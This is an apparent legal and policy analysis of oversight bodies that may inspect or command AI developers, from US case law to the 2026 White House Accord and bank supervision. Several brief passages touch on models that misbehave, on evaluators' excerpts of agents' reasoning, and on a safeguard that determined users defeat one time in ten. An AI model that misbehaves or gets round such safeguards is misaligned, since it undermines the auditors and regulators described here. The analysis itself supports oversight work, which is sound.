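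When confidential material is also evidence of danger, a power to redact a report can have the same effect as a power to approve its text. Someone with experience of past dealings told Reuters that confidential material and evidence of danger often overlap. Details of how a company trained a model may be its most valuable secret and also the best explanation of why the model misbehaves. So the terms for explaining redactions matter almost as much as the terms for making them. Apollo may describe how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It may not publish what employees have told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

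The Hugging Face report used a similar device. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers learn, for example, that the company withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model, but they have to take the investigators' word that nothing else important is missing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a fuller private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

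## Constitutional and statutory limits on each power

Outside evaluators work at OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement, so the companies can negotiate what the evaluators see and publish. A government that wants access without the companies' consent must respect their constitutional rights. To order changes to a model, it also needs a statute that authorises such orders. American courts have generally let agencies demand corporate records under standards that are easy to meet, and have more closely scrutinised orders to change how a business operates, but several recent rulings depart from this pattern.

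### Demanding records

The leading American case on document demands is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. About four years after they reported that they were complying, it demanded new and far more detailed reports, without evidence that anyone had broken the order. Two producers refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FTC. The Court held that an agency's demand is lawful if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Justice Robert Jackson compared agencies to a grand jury, which may investigate simply because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. He added that corporations, unlike people, have no constitutional right to withhold evidence that incriminates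 them.

A regulator with statutory authority over AI risks could easily meet this test. It could probably demand every evaluation of one model's ability to break into computer networks and the incident reports from the same months. A demand for "everything about safety" might be too indefinite, though the developer would have to ask the agency to narrow it before expecting help from a court.

The power to require reports is also limited by what counts as a report. One of the salt companies warned that the FTC might next make car manufacturers file automobiles with their reports, and Jackson replied that the power stopped considerably short of that. A model's weights are closer to the automobile than to a report about it. An agency that wants to test the weights itself would therefore be wise to seek an explicit right to do so rather than rely on a general power to require reports.

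### Entering the premises

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. Justice Byron White's opinion in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into a locked warehouse. Without consent, officials need a warrant to enter the parts of a business closed to the public, so that inspectors alone do not decide whom to search.

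In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter an Idaho electrical and plumbing business after its owner refused him entry. The agency had picked the business in its ordinary selection process. To get a warrant, it only had to show that it had chosen the business under reasonable inspection standards. It did not need to suspect a violation or warn the owner first.

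The Court also rejected the argument that the presence of employees opens a workplace to officials. Employees may report what they see at work, but a government inspector "is not an employee." So although a developer can give an embedded evaluator employee-level access by contract, an official cannot claim the same access merely because the staff have it.

Courts relax the warrant rule for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know to expect inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), Justice Harry Blackmun set three conditions for warrantless inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion. The case involved a Brooklyn junkyard where police had found stolen vehicles.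 New York had regulated vehicle dismantlers under the relevant law only since 1973, but Blackmun treated them as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had supervised for at least 140 years.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed this exception. A city ordinance let police read motel guest registers on demand and arrest an owner who refused. By five votes to four, the Court held that owners must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they face a penalty. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Even if motels had qualified as closely regulated, the ordinance would have failed because the city had not shown that it needed to inspect registers without prior review, and nothing limited which motels officers searched or how often.

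To justify warrantless inspections by an official stationed at an AI laboratory, the government could argue that frontier AI is dangerous enough to qualify as a closely regulated industry, even if its regulation is recent. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, that the need for a warrant ultimately depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is. But AI is not obviously a branch of any older regulated trade, and a single new inspection law might not be enough to make it closely regulated. New York's own officials could not rely on the warrant exception for such industries in any case, because the state's highest court rejected it under the state constitution in 1992.

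A legislature could avoid this uncertainty by scheduling the official's visits and requiring a subpoena, a formal demand that the developer can challenge, for anything the developer declines to show. Under *Patel*, officers can issue such subpoenas themselves on a simple form. The Court also said that police who fear tampering may guard a register until a hearing. The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be an order to preserve logs and checkpoints. The legislature could also require inspections of models before release, because White declined to question licensing programmes that require an inspection before a company markets a product. Unlimited access to staff messages and every training run would be the hardest to defend, since the official alone would decide where to look.

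The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so evaluators who enter by contract need no warrant. The amendment could apply if a law forced developers to admit private auditors who report to an agency. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to private railways that tested workers for drugs under federal rules.

### Publishing information and reporting it in confidence

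A duty to publish safety information also raises a First Amendment question, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are most lenient when the government requires a business to give customers facts about its own products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome.

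The Supreme Court declined to apply this lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres to post notices about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The notices were not about the centres' own services, and abortion is a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against a requirement that large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the reports would make companies express opinions on contested subjects, and it applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

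In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from opinions more precisely in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let the state require large companies to publish emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. These were facts relevant to investors, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial state interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. It found that the state probably could not require companies to publish their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or their own assessments of climate-related financial risk. The ruling is preliminary, and the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that one judge, Mark Bennett, would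 have blocked all the emissions reporting, reasoning that a disclosure is not commercial speech just because it is useful to investors.

By this reasoning, California could more safely require an AI developer to publish its training compute, its number of security incidents or the results of a specified test than its opinion on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. A regulator could reply that a developer's assessment of its own model resembles a product warning, whereas the climate law asked companies to predict new legislation and reputational harm. Safety frameworks and safety cases contain both facts and judgements, so a court might uphold a duty to publish some parts and strike down the rest.

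Confidential reporting requirements are easier to defend than public ones because the company does not have to deliver a message to the public and the agency can tie its request to enforcement, but they can still be challenged. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities report their major donors to the attorney general in confidence. The state had rarely used the lists in investigations, and it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings online. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against requiring online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children, even though the law kept those reports confidential. A regulator's request is therefore easiest to defend when it seeks existing records and facts, and harder to defend when it requires a developer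 to write down an opinion, even confidentially.

The first major test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics, including the datasets' sources, their size, and whether they contain personal information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which groups the data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes trade secrets without compensation. It contends that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. California replies that the law requires facts about a product and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

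On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions on climate and drug-price disclosure. But Popular AI notes that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI can keep arguing that the law is unconstitutional even if California wins.

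### Trade secrets in a regulator's hands

xAI's property claim draws on a line of cases about what the government may do with secrets it has obtained. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclosing its test data and using the data to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosure can amount to a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Whether it did depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute had promised confidentiality, so breaking that promise could be a taking. From late 1978 the law told companies in advance how the EPA might use their data, and a company that still applied to sell a pesticide had accepted those terms. Where there was a taking, the usual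 remedy was payment, not an order keeping the data secret.

A legislature could apply the same approach to AI by stating who may see developers' records and what may become public before developers submit anything. Developers could object by citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court described Monsanto's bargain as an exchange for a licence to sell dangerous chemicals and held that permission to sell raisins was not a comparable benefit. It is unclear whether a court would treat permission to sell a frontier model more like permission to sell pesticides or permission to sell raisins. A public health purpose does not always defeat a property claim either. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

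A developer also has to show that the information it would have to publish is a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal found xAI's property claim too abstract to meet this requirement.

Confidential submission avoids most of these problems. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and freedom of information law exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. Neither rule prevents hacking, so developers may reasonably ask whether an agency can protect model weights as well as they can.

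### Orders to change or withhold a model

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have shifted power generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The EPA had relied on a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act, and the Court held that a decision of such economic and political significance needed clear authorisation from Congress. An agency that tried to halt frontier training under a general consumer protection law would face the same objection. The objection would be weaker against a rule requiring one inexpensive safeguard in one kind of product.

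*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also weakened agencies' legal position by requiring judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Since 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading even if they would have read the statute differently. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to require "appropriate" safeguards, but the courts decide how far it extends. States write the statutes for their own agencies, and state courts interpret them, so neither ruling directly limits a state regulator acting under state law.

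Even an agency with clear authority must use fair procedures. The same statute that let the FTC demand reports from the salt companies required the agency to hold a hearing before ordering them to change their practices. The Constitution generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away an important interest, but officials can act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop mining immediately if it posed an imminent danger, because the company could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A power to suspend an AI model could follow that design, though a hearing six months later would be of little use to a developer whose product may be out of date within weeks.

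Orders governing a model's output could also face a First Amendment challenge. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts have yet to settle the question. Separately, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) bars officials from using informal threats to coerce companies into suppressing speech.

### How far courts favour inspection

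*Morton Salt* and *West Virginia v. EPA* together support the view that courts read inspection powers more generously than powers of control. In both cases, an agency had found a new use for an old statute. The Supreme Court said in *Morton Salt* that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, but in *West Virginia* it treated the new use as a reason for doubt. Much of this difference is due to the stakes, since the salt companies had to write reports, whereas the EPA's plan would have reorganised an industry.

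The counterexamples are too important to treat as rare exceptions. The motel owners in *Patel* won their challenge to police reading their records on demand, though they did not dispute that Los Angeles could tell them which records to keep. *Loper Bright* also began as a dispute about inspection, because the government had made herring fishers pay for observers on their boats. Congress had clearly allowed the observers but had not clearly said that these fishers must pay for them, and the Supreme Court sent that question back to the lower courts. A law on embedded evaluators should therefore specify who pays them.

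In the Californian climate case, the Ninth Circuit named direct regulation of emissions as a less restrictive way to reduce them than making companies publish assessments of climate risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). In July 2026, the same court upheld a zero-emission standard that the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area was phasing in for appliances such as boilers. The regulator had decided that only a zero-emission standard for appliances and other fixed sources would meet federal ozone limits (Ninth Circuit, 2026). That ruling may not be final, because Rinnai America Corporation's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) asked a larger panel of judges to reconsider it.

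Courts favour inspection when an agency requests relevant facts in confidence and gives the company a chance to object. They are much less permissive when officials want to enter without review, publish what they find or make a company state opinions. For an agency working under old laws, inspection is still easier to defend than ordering engineering changes, which the agency may lack authority to do. That advantage is smaller for a legislature writing a new law, because Congress can usually grant the missing authority with a clearly worded statute. It cannot use a statute to make a disclosure duty valid if the duty violates the First Amendment, so it would have to require less disclosure or require it in a different way.

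### The European approach

European law relies less on warrants and more on confidentiality, proportionality and review by courts. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and they must secure what they collect and delete it once they no longer need it. These duties would cover material obtained under the Act's articles on investigating general-purpose models.

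The European Court of Human Rights extended the right to respect for the home to company premises in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002). Officials can sometimes enter without a judge's permission, but the company must then have effective review afterwards. In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice accepted European Commission inspections on that basis. But it annulled two later inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors, before the first visit, about a separate suspicion that the visit did not cover. A regulator could create the same problem by entering an AI laboratory to examine a security incident and then searching for evidence about training data.

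Demands for information also face limits beyond those in *Morton Salt*. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission, when investigating breaches of competition law, could require a company to hand over documents but not to give answers that admitted the breach. A European developer might therefore have to hand over the results of a failed safety test but be entitled not to say that the failure broke the law.

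Proportionality applies to both powers. A measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and impose no burden out of proportion to its benefit. If blocking one feature would remove a risk as effectively as withdrawing the whole model, the regulator should block the feature. The regulator needs detailed information about the model to know whether the narrower measure would be as effective, so a regulator with weak inspection powers may struggle to justify its strongest orders.

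## Overseers that may inspect but not command

Several American public bodies can see almost all of an organisation's information but cannot tell it what to do. Their findings lead to changes only when somebody else has the authority to act on them and a reason to use it. A federal agency has superiors who meet both conditions, but a private AI developer may not.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general is an official who looks for fraud, waste and mismanagement inside a federal agency. Congress set up such offices across much of the government in 1978, with rights similar to those AI evaluators now want from developers. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* gives each inspector general timely access to all the agency's records on the programmes under review, office space inside the agency and direct contact with its head. An inspector general can also take sworn statements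 and subpoena records from outsiders. But if the agency unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general cannot subpoena it and has to report the refusal to the agency's head.

Inspectors general had a right to "all records," but its scope was disputed. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some material, such as grand jury evidence, from the Justice Department's inspector general on the ground that other laws kept it confidential. The department's lawyers largely agreed with the FBI in 2015. Congress responded in 2016 by making the right of access override other laws unless they expressly limit inspectors general. The Attorney General can still refuse to give grand jury material to other agencies' inspectors general, but must explain the refusal to Congress. Developers could similarly resist an AI auditor with a right to "all safety information" by citing privacy law or contracts with customers,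 so legislators would need to specify which of those duties the auditor's right overrides.

An agency head may transfer related functions to the inspector general but not "program operating responsibilities", a ban now codified at *5 U.S.C. § 422*. Without it, inspectors general could end up auditing their own office's decisions.

Courts have had to decide when inspection itself becomes part of operating a programme. The Railroad Retirement Board pays benefits to railway workers out of taxes and contributions from the railways. It could audit the railways' payroll reports but never had. It only compared the figures with those the companies gave the tax authorities. In September 1988 the Board's inspector general began auditing railways himself, and found that every company in the first round had underpaid. When Burlington Northern refused to take part in 1990, he subpoenaed its payroll records.

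In *Burlington Northern Railroad Co. v. Office of Inspector General* (1993), Judge Carolyn King, writing for a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the subpoena. The inspector general had told Congress that he hoped to audit the largest railways every five or six years. After the company objected, the Justice Department advised him that he could audit it as a check on the Board's methods. He then gave that as his reason, but the trial judge did not believe it. King held that an inspector general may not carry out an agency's compliance audits as part of a long-term plan, because nobody would then be left to oversee that work.

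The inspector general had claimed no right to change how a railway ran its payroll. His reports would have gone to the Board and the tax authorities, which could have demanded payment. King nevertheless treated routine inspection of private companies as the Board's work. She added that he could lawfully audit the same companies if he suspected fraud or wanted to test the Board's methods, so the limit depended on his purpose more than on the records he wanted. By 2002 the Board had its own audit section, and the Railroad Retirement Board Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Audit and Compliance Section* (2002) examined that section's work.

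The inspection in *Truckers United for Safety v. Mead* (2001) was far more intrusive. The Department of Transportation was checking whether five trucking companies kept proper safety records. Chief Judge Harry Edwards recounted that the department brought in its inspector general to use his supposed powers of search and seizure. Trucknews' *Court* (2001) reports that armed agents raided the companies without notice in 1998 and took business records, and that the companies' lawyer said this left them unable to bill customers or pay drivers. The appeals court held that the inspector general could investigate how the department ran its safety programme but could not help it enforce the rules against truckers.

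The appeals court ordered the inspector general to return the records but did not forbid future investigations, according to Truckinginfo's *Appeals Court Finds DOT Inspector General Out of Bounds*. The inspector general's office read a new law, passed by Congress in 1999, as confirming its authority to investigate crimes by truckers, but the court declined to interpret that law. TTNews' *Carriers Get Support in Ruling* reports that the trial judge, Thomas Hogan, had warned that this kind of work endangered the inspector general's independence.

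An AI agency could therefore have an inspector general who checks how well its staff examine developers, but under these rulings the inspector general could not take over routine examinations unless Congress authorized it. The concern about independence also applies to evaluators embedded in a company, because an evaluator who helps redesign a failed classifier is a poor choice to judge the new version.

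### Congress and its auditor

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, can demand an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. But in *Walker v. Cheney* (2002), a federal judge dismissed the Comptroller General's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General had suffered no injury that entitled him to sue. In 2017, Congress reaffirmed the right to sue. GAO's ordinary access rights cover agencies and some of their contractors, so it would need a new statute to audit a developer that sells only to private customers.

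GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Under a 1985 deficit-reduction law, two budget offices estimated the deficit, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, used their work to specify cuts, and the President had to order exactly those cuts. The Court held that because Congress may not execute the laws, it could not give this job to an officer it could remove. The Court left in place the law's fallback procedure, under which the budget offices' figures would go to Congress as advice instead of binding the President, and Congress could vote on the cuts as ordinary legislation.

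*Bowsher* allows Congress to give one body the power both to inspect and to direct, as long as Congress does not control the officials who issue the orders.

Congress faces a similar limit when it acts directly. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and immigration officials decided to let him remain in the United States. The House of Representatives voted to overrule them under a law that let either chamber do so alone. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change such a decision only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President. The Court distinguished this veto from laws that require officials to report a new rule and wait before it takes effect, which give Congress time to legislate. By the same logic, a congressional committee could not hold a veto over the release of an AI model. Congress could probably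 require a developer to report a planned release and wait 60 days, as long as only a new statute could extend the delay.

Congress can also question private companies. The Supreme Court confirmed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that either chamber may compel testimony to help it legislate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court added that Congress may not expose private affairs for the sake of exposure or act as a law enforcement agency. A committee considering an AI bill could demand incident logs from OpenAI and hold a public hearing about them, but it could not order OpenAI to retrain a model.

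### Visitation and law enforcement

Visitation is the old name for a superior's right to look into a corporation's affairs. In English law, bishops visited church bodies, and founders or their heirs visited colleges and charities. These visitors could often correct the abuses they found, so the traditional power combined inspection with direction. The National Bank Act reserves "visitorial powers" over nationally chartered banks largely to the federal government, whose bank examiners use them today.

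In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court distinguished law enforcement from visitation, which Justice Antonin Scalia described as the right to inspect a corporation's books on demand. New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for unpublished lending data to check for racial discrimination in mortgages. He had not sued, and his letters made clear that he might subpoena the data. The Court held, five to four, that he could sue the banks under the state's fair-lending law but could not subpoena their records on his own authority. A state that goes to court has less freedom than one that can inspect on demand, because it needs grounds for its case before it can obtain documents, and a judge controls what it gets.

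This left New York in the opposite position to an inspector general. It could ask a judge to order a bank to change its practices, but could not first examine the bank's files to find out whether the state had a case. A federal AI law that reserved inspection to a federal agency in the same terms could leave state attorneys general in that position with developers, and they would have to build their cases from leaks, public reports and tests of released products.

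### How findings lead to action

An inspector general's recommendations matter mainly because the agency's head can order the changes and must answer for refusing them. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-452* (1978) requires inspectors general to keep the agency's head and Congress informed of serious problems, recommend corrective action and report on progress. Under a later law, the agency's head must decide within six months what to do about each finding, and the agency must finish within twelve months of the report. The head may reject a recommendation, but if the agency accepts it and misses the deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every half-yearly report until the work is complete. Congress, which controls the agency's budget, reads those reports, and journalists can too.

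GAO relies on similar pressure. An agency's head has 180 days to tell Congress what the agency has done about GAO's recommendations. By GAO's own count, agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years, so advice can change what large organisations do. But the count doesn't separate easy recommendations from difficult ones, and GAO has some reason to recommend what agencies are likely to accept.

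A superior can also remove the inspector. In January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. An auditor has even less protection if the developer can decline to renew its contract.

In a private AI company, the board of directors is the closest equivalent to an agency's head. It can order the chief executive to delay a release or fix a safeguard without having to prove that anyone has broken a law. But directors have duties to the company and its investors, for whom a delay may be very expensive, and they may have less power in practice than they do formally. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff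 threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

Courts are more independent, but they act only when somebody brings a case under a law or contract. A regulator with the power to direct developers could act sooner and on its own initiative. The auditors could then leave all orders to the regulator, though the developer would have more reason to be guarded with the auditors.

### Corporate monitors

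A corporate monitor can inspect a company but not command it, while a prosecutor has the power to respond to what the monitor finds. When the US Justice Department settles a criminal case with a company, it may agree to postpone the prosecution and eventually drop the charges if the company meets certain conditions. One condition may be that the company pays an outside expert, called a monitor, to examine its compliance for a few years. The monitor reports to both the department and the company.

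A monitor can recommend changes but usually cannot impose them. In many foreign-bribery settlements, the company has 150 days to adopt the monitor's recommendations. Within the first 60 days it may object to a recommendation as, for example, unduly burdensome or too expensive, but must then propose another way to achieve the same aim. If the two sides still disagree after a further 45 days, they consult the department. The company need not adopt the disputed change in the meantime, but prosecutors may count its refusal against it in deciding whether it has kept the agreement. If they decide it has not, they can revive the charges.

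Prosecutors have acted on this threat. The Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson accepted a monitor in a 2019 bribery settlement. The Justice Department later concluded that Ericsson had failed to disclose information about past misconduct, and in 2023 the company pleaded guilty to the original charges and paid more than $206 million. Because Ericsson had broken its duty to disclose, the case is better evidence that prosecutors will punish a company for withholding information than for rejecting advice.

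These settlements put little pressure on companies through publicity or the courts. A trial judge tried to release a redacted report by the monitor of HSBC, a bank that had admitted failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. In 2017 a federal appeals court reversed the decision, holding that the report was not a court document and that the judge had no general authority to supervise the settlement.

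A court, rather than a prosecutor, can appoint the monitor. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, she appointed a monitor to assess the company's antitrust compliance programme. Apple objected to his fees and to his demands for interviews with senior executives. In 2014 an appeals court let him continue on the understanding that he would assess the programme and the training but not investigate whether employees were obeying the law. At an AI developer, the same limit would restrict a monitor to something like a governance-level audit.

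Both arrangements began with a finding or accusation that the company had broken the law. A developer that hires an auditor voluntarily has no suspended charge or court order to worry about if it ignores the advice.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks the controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved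 and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties and gives the government no right to see the auditors' reports. According to Business Standard, it also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Its text states that turning the measures into law may one day make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

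The signatories agreed on their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a softer commitment on the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing. The companies also set no date for responding to the auditors' findings.

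| Overseer | Who can act on a finding | Time allowed for a response | Who learns of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The agency's head | Six months to decide, twelve to finish | Congress, and often the public |
| GAO | The agency's head, or Congress by passing a law | 180 days to reply | Congress, and usually the public |
| Corporate monitor | The company, under threat of prosecution | Often 150 days to adopt the change | The Justice Department |
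| Auditor under the accord | The company's management and board committee | None set | The board committee |

Suppose an auditor finds that a safeguard against requests for help with cyberattacks fails once in ten determined attempts. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the auditor assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". If the company intended to block only casual misuse, the auditor might have to report that the safeguard works. If the auditor reports a failure, the committee can tell management to fix it. The committee could also accept management's view that the risk is tolerable, and people outside the company might not find out.

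The auditor's independence is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design the controls could then assess them, which is close to the problem that Congress and the courts tried to prevent with inspectors general. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

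The committee depends on whoever elects the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and could replace directors who insisted on an expensive remedy. Shareholders of companies incorporated in Delaware have some recourse in court, though usually only after the harm has occurred. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's highest court let a shareholder's suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove, but a committee that did nothing about an auditor's written warning would have left useful evidence.

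A legislature could strengthen the arrangement without giving officials any say over engineering. It could set a deadline for the committee to answer each serious finding, and require the company to send the auditor's report confidentially to an agency whenever the committee rejects a remedy. The agency could not overrule the committee, but the directors would know that its officials had read the warning.

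## Regulators that may inspect and also order changes

Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors, British workplace inspectors and aviation engineers, or their agencies, can order a company to act on their findings without having to persuade its board. All four groups have broad access to information. They differ more in what they must establish before ordering a change, which affects how quickly they act.

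| Regime | What inspectors may see | What the regulator may order | What it must find first | Who stays responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banking | All of a bank's affairs, with officers under oath | Corrective action, an end to a practice, removal of officials | A breach of law, or an imprudent practice that threatens material financial harm | The bank's directors and managers |
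| US nuclear power | The plant, on the same terms as its employees | Changes to equipment, design or procedures, or a shutdown | A breach, inadequate protection, or a substantial safety gain that justifies its cost | The company that holds the licence |
| British workplace safety | Workplaces, documents and staff | A remedy by a deadline, or an immediate stop | In the inspector's opinion, a breach of law or a risk of serious injury | The employer |
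| US aviation | Designs, test data and factories | Refusal of a new design, or repair or grounding of aircraft in service | For a new design, nothing, as the maker must prove compliance; later, an unsafe condition | The maker for the design, the airline for its operation |

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Three federal agencies examine American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Dedicated teams of examiners monitor the largest banks all year. A bank that shows examiners a legally privileged document can still assert the privilege against everyone else, which removes one reason to withhold the document.

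In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), the former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo explains why banking needs examiners as well as rules. Nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental regulator can measure a factory's emissions. The rules therefore set requirements for things that regulators can measure, such as capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks then adapt to these requirements. For example, when international rules required no capital against credit lines of up to a year, banks began to offer lines lasting just under a year. Examiners look for practices like this, which comply with the rules but defeat their purpose.

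In the nineteenth century the OCC's main sanction was to close a bank, which was too drastic for most problems. In 1966 Congress added orders to stop a practice and to remove officials, and in 1978 it added fines. Today examiners often start with a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written notice that the bank should correct a problem. An MRA has no immediate consequences, but if the bank doesn't correct the problem, the agency can lower its rating, hold up a merger or begin formal proceedings.

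The Federal Reserve had all these powers over Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and failed in March 2023. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with roughly 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of their money into bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would lower their value by about 6%. Rates rose steeply in 2022, and the bonds lost value. The bank did not have to deduct most of these losses from its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds, so it still comfortably met its capital requirements. It reported equity of $15 billion at the end of 2022, but its equity at market prices was minus $3 billion.

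Examiners recorded some of the problems. In July 2022 the bank held fewer liquid assets than its own stress test required, but examiners seem to have accepted managers' argument that the shortfall was "operational" rather than real. When the bank's models showed too much risk, it changed the models' assumptions and kept its investments, and the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

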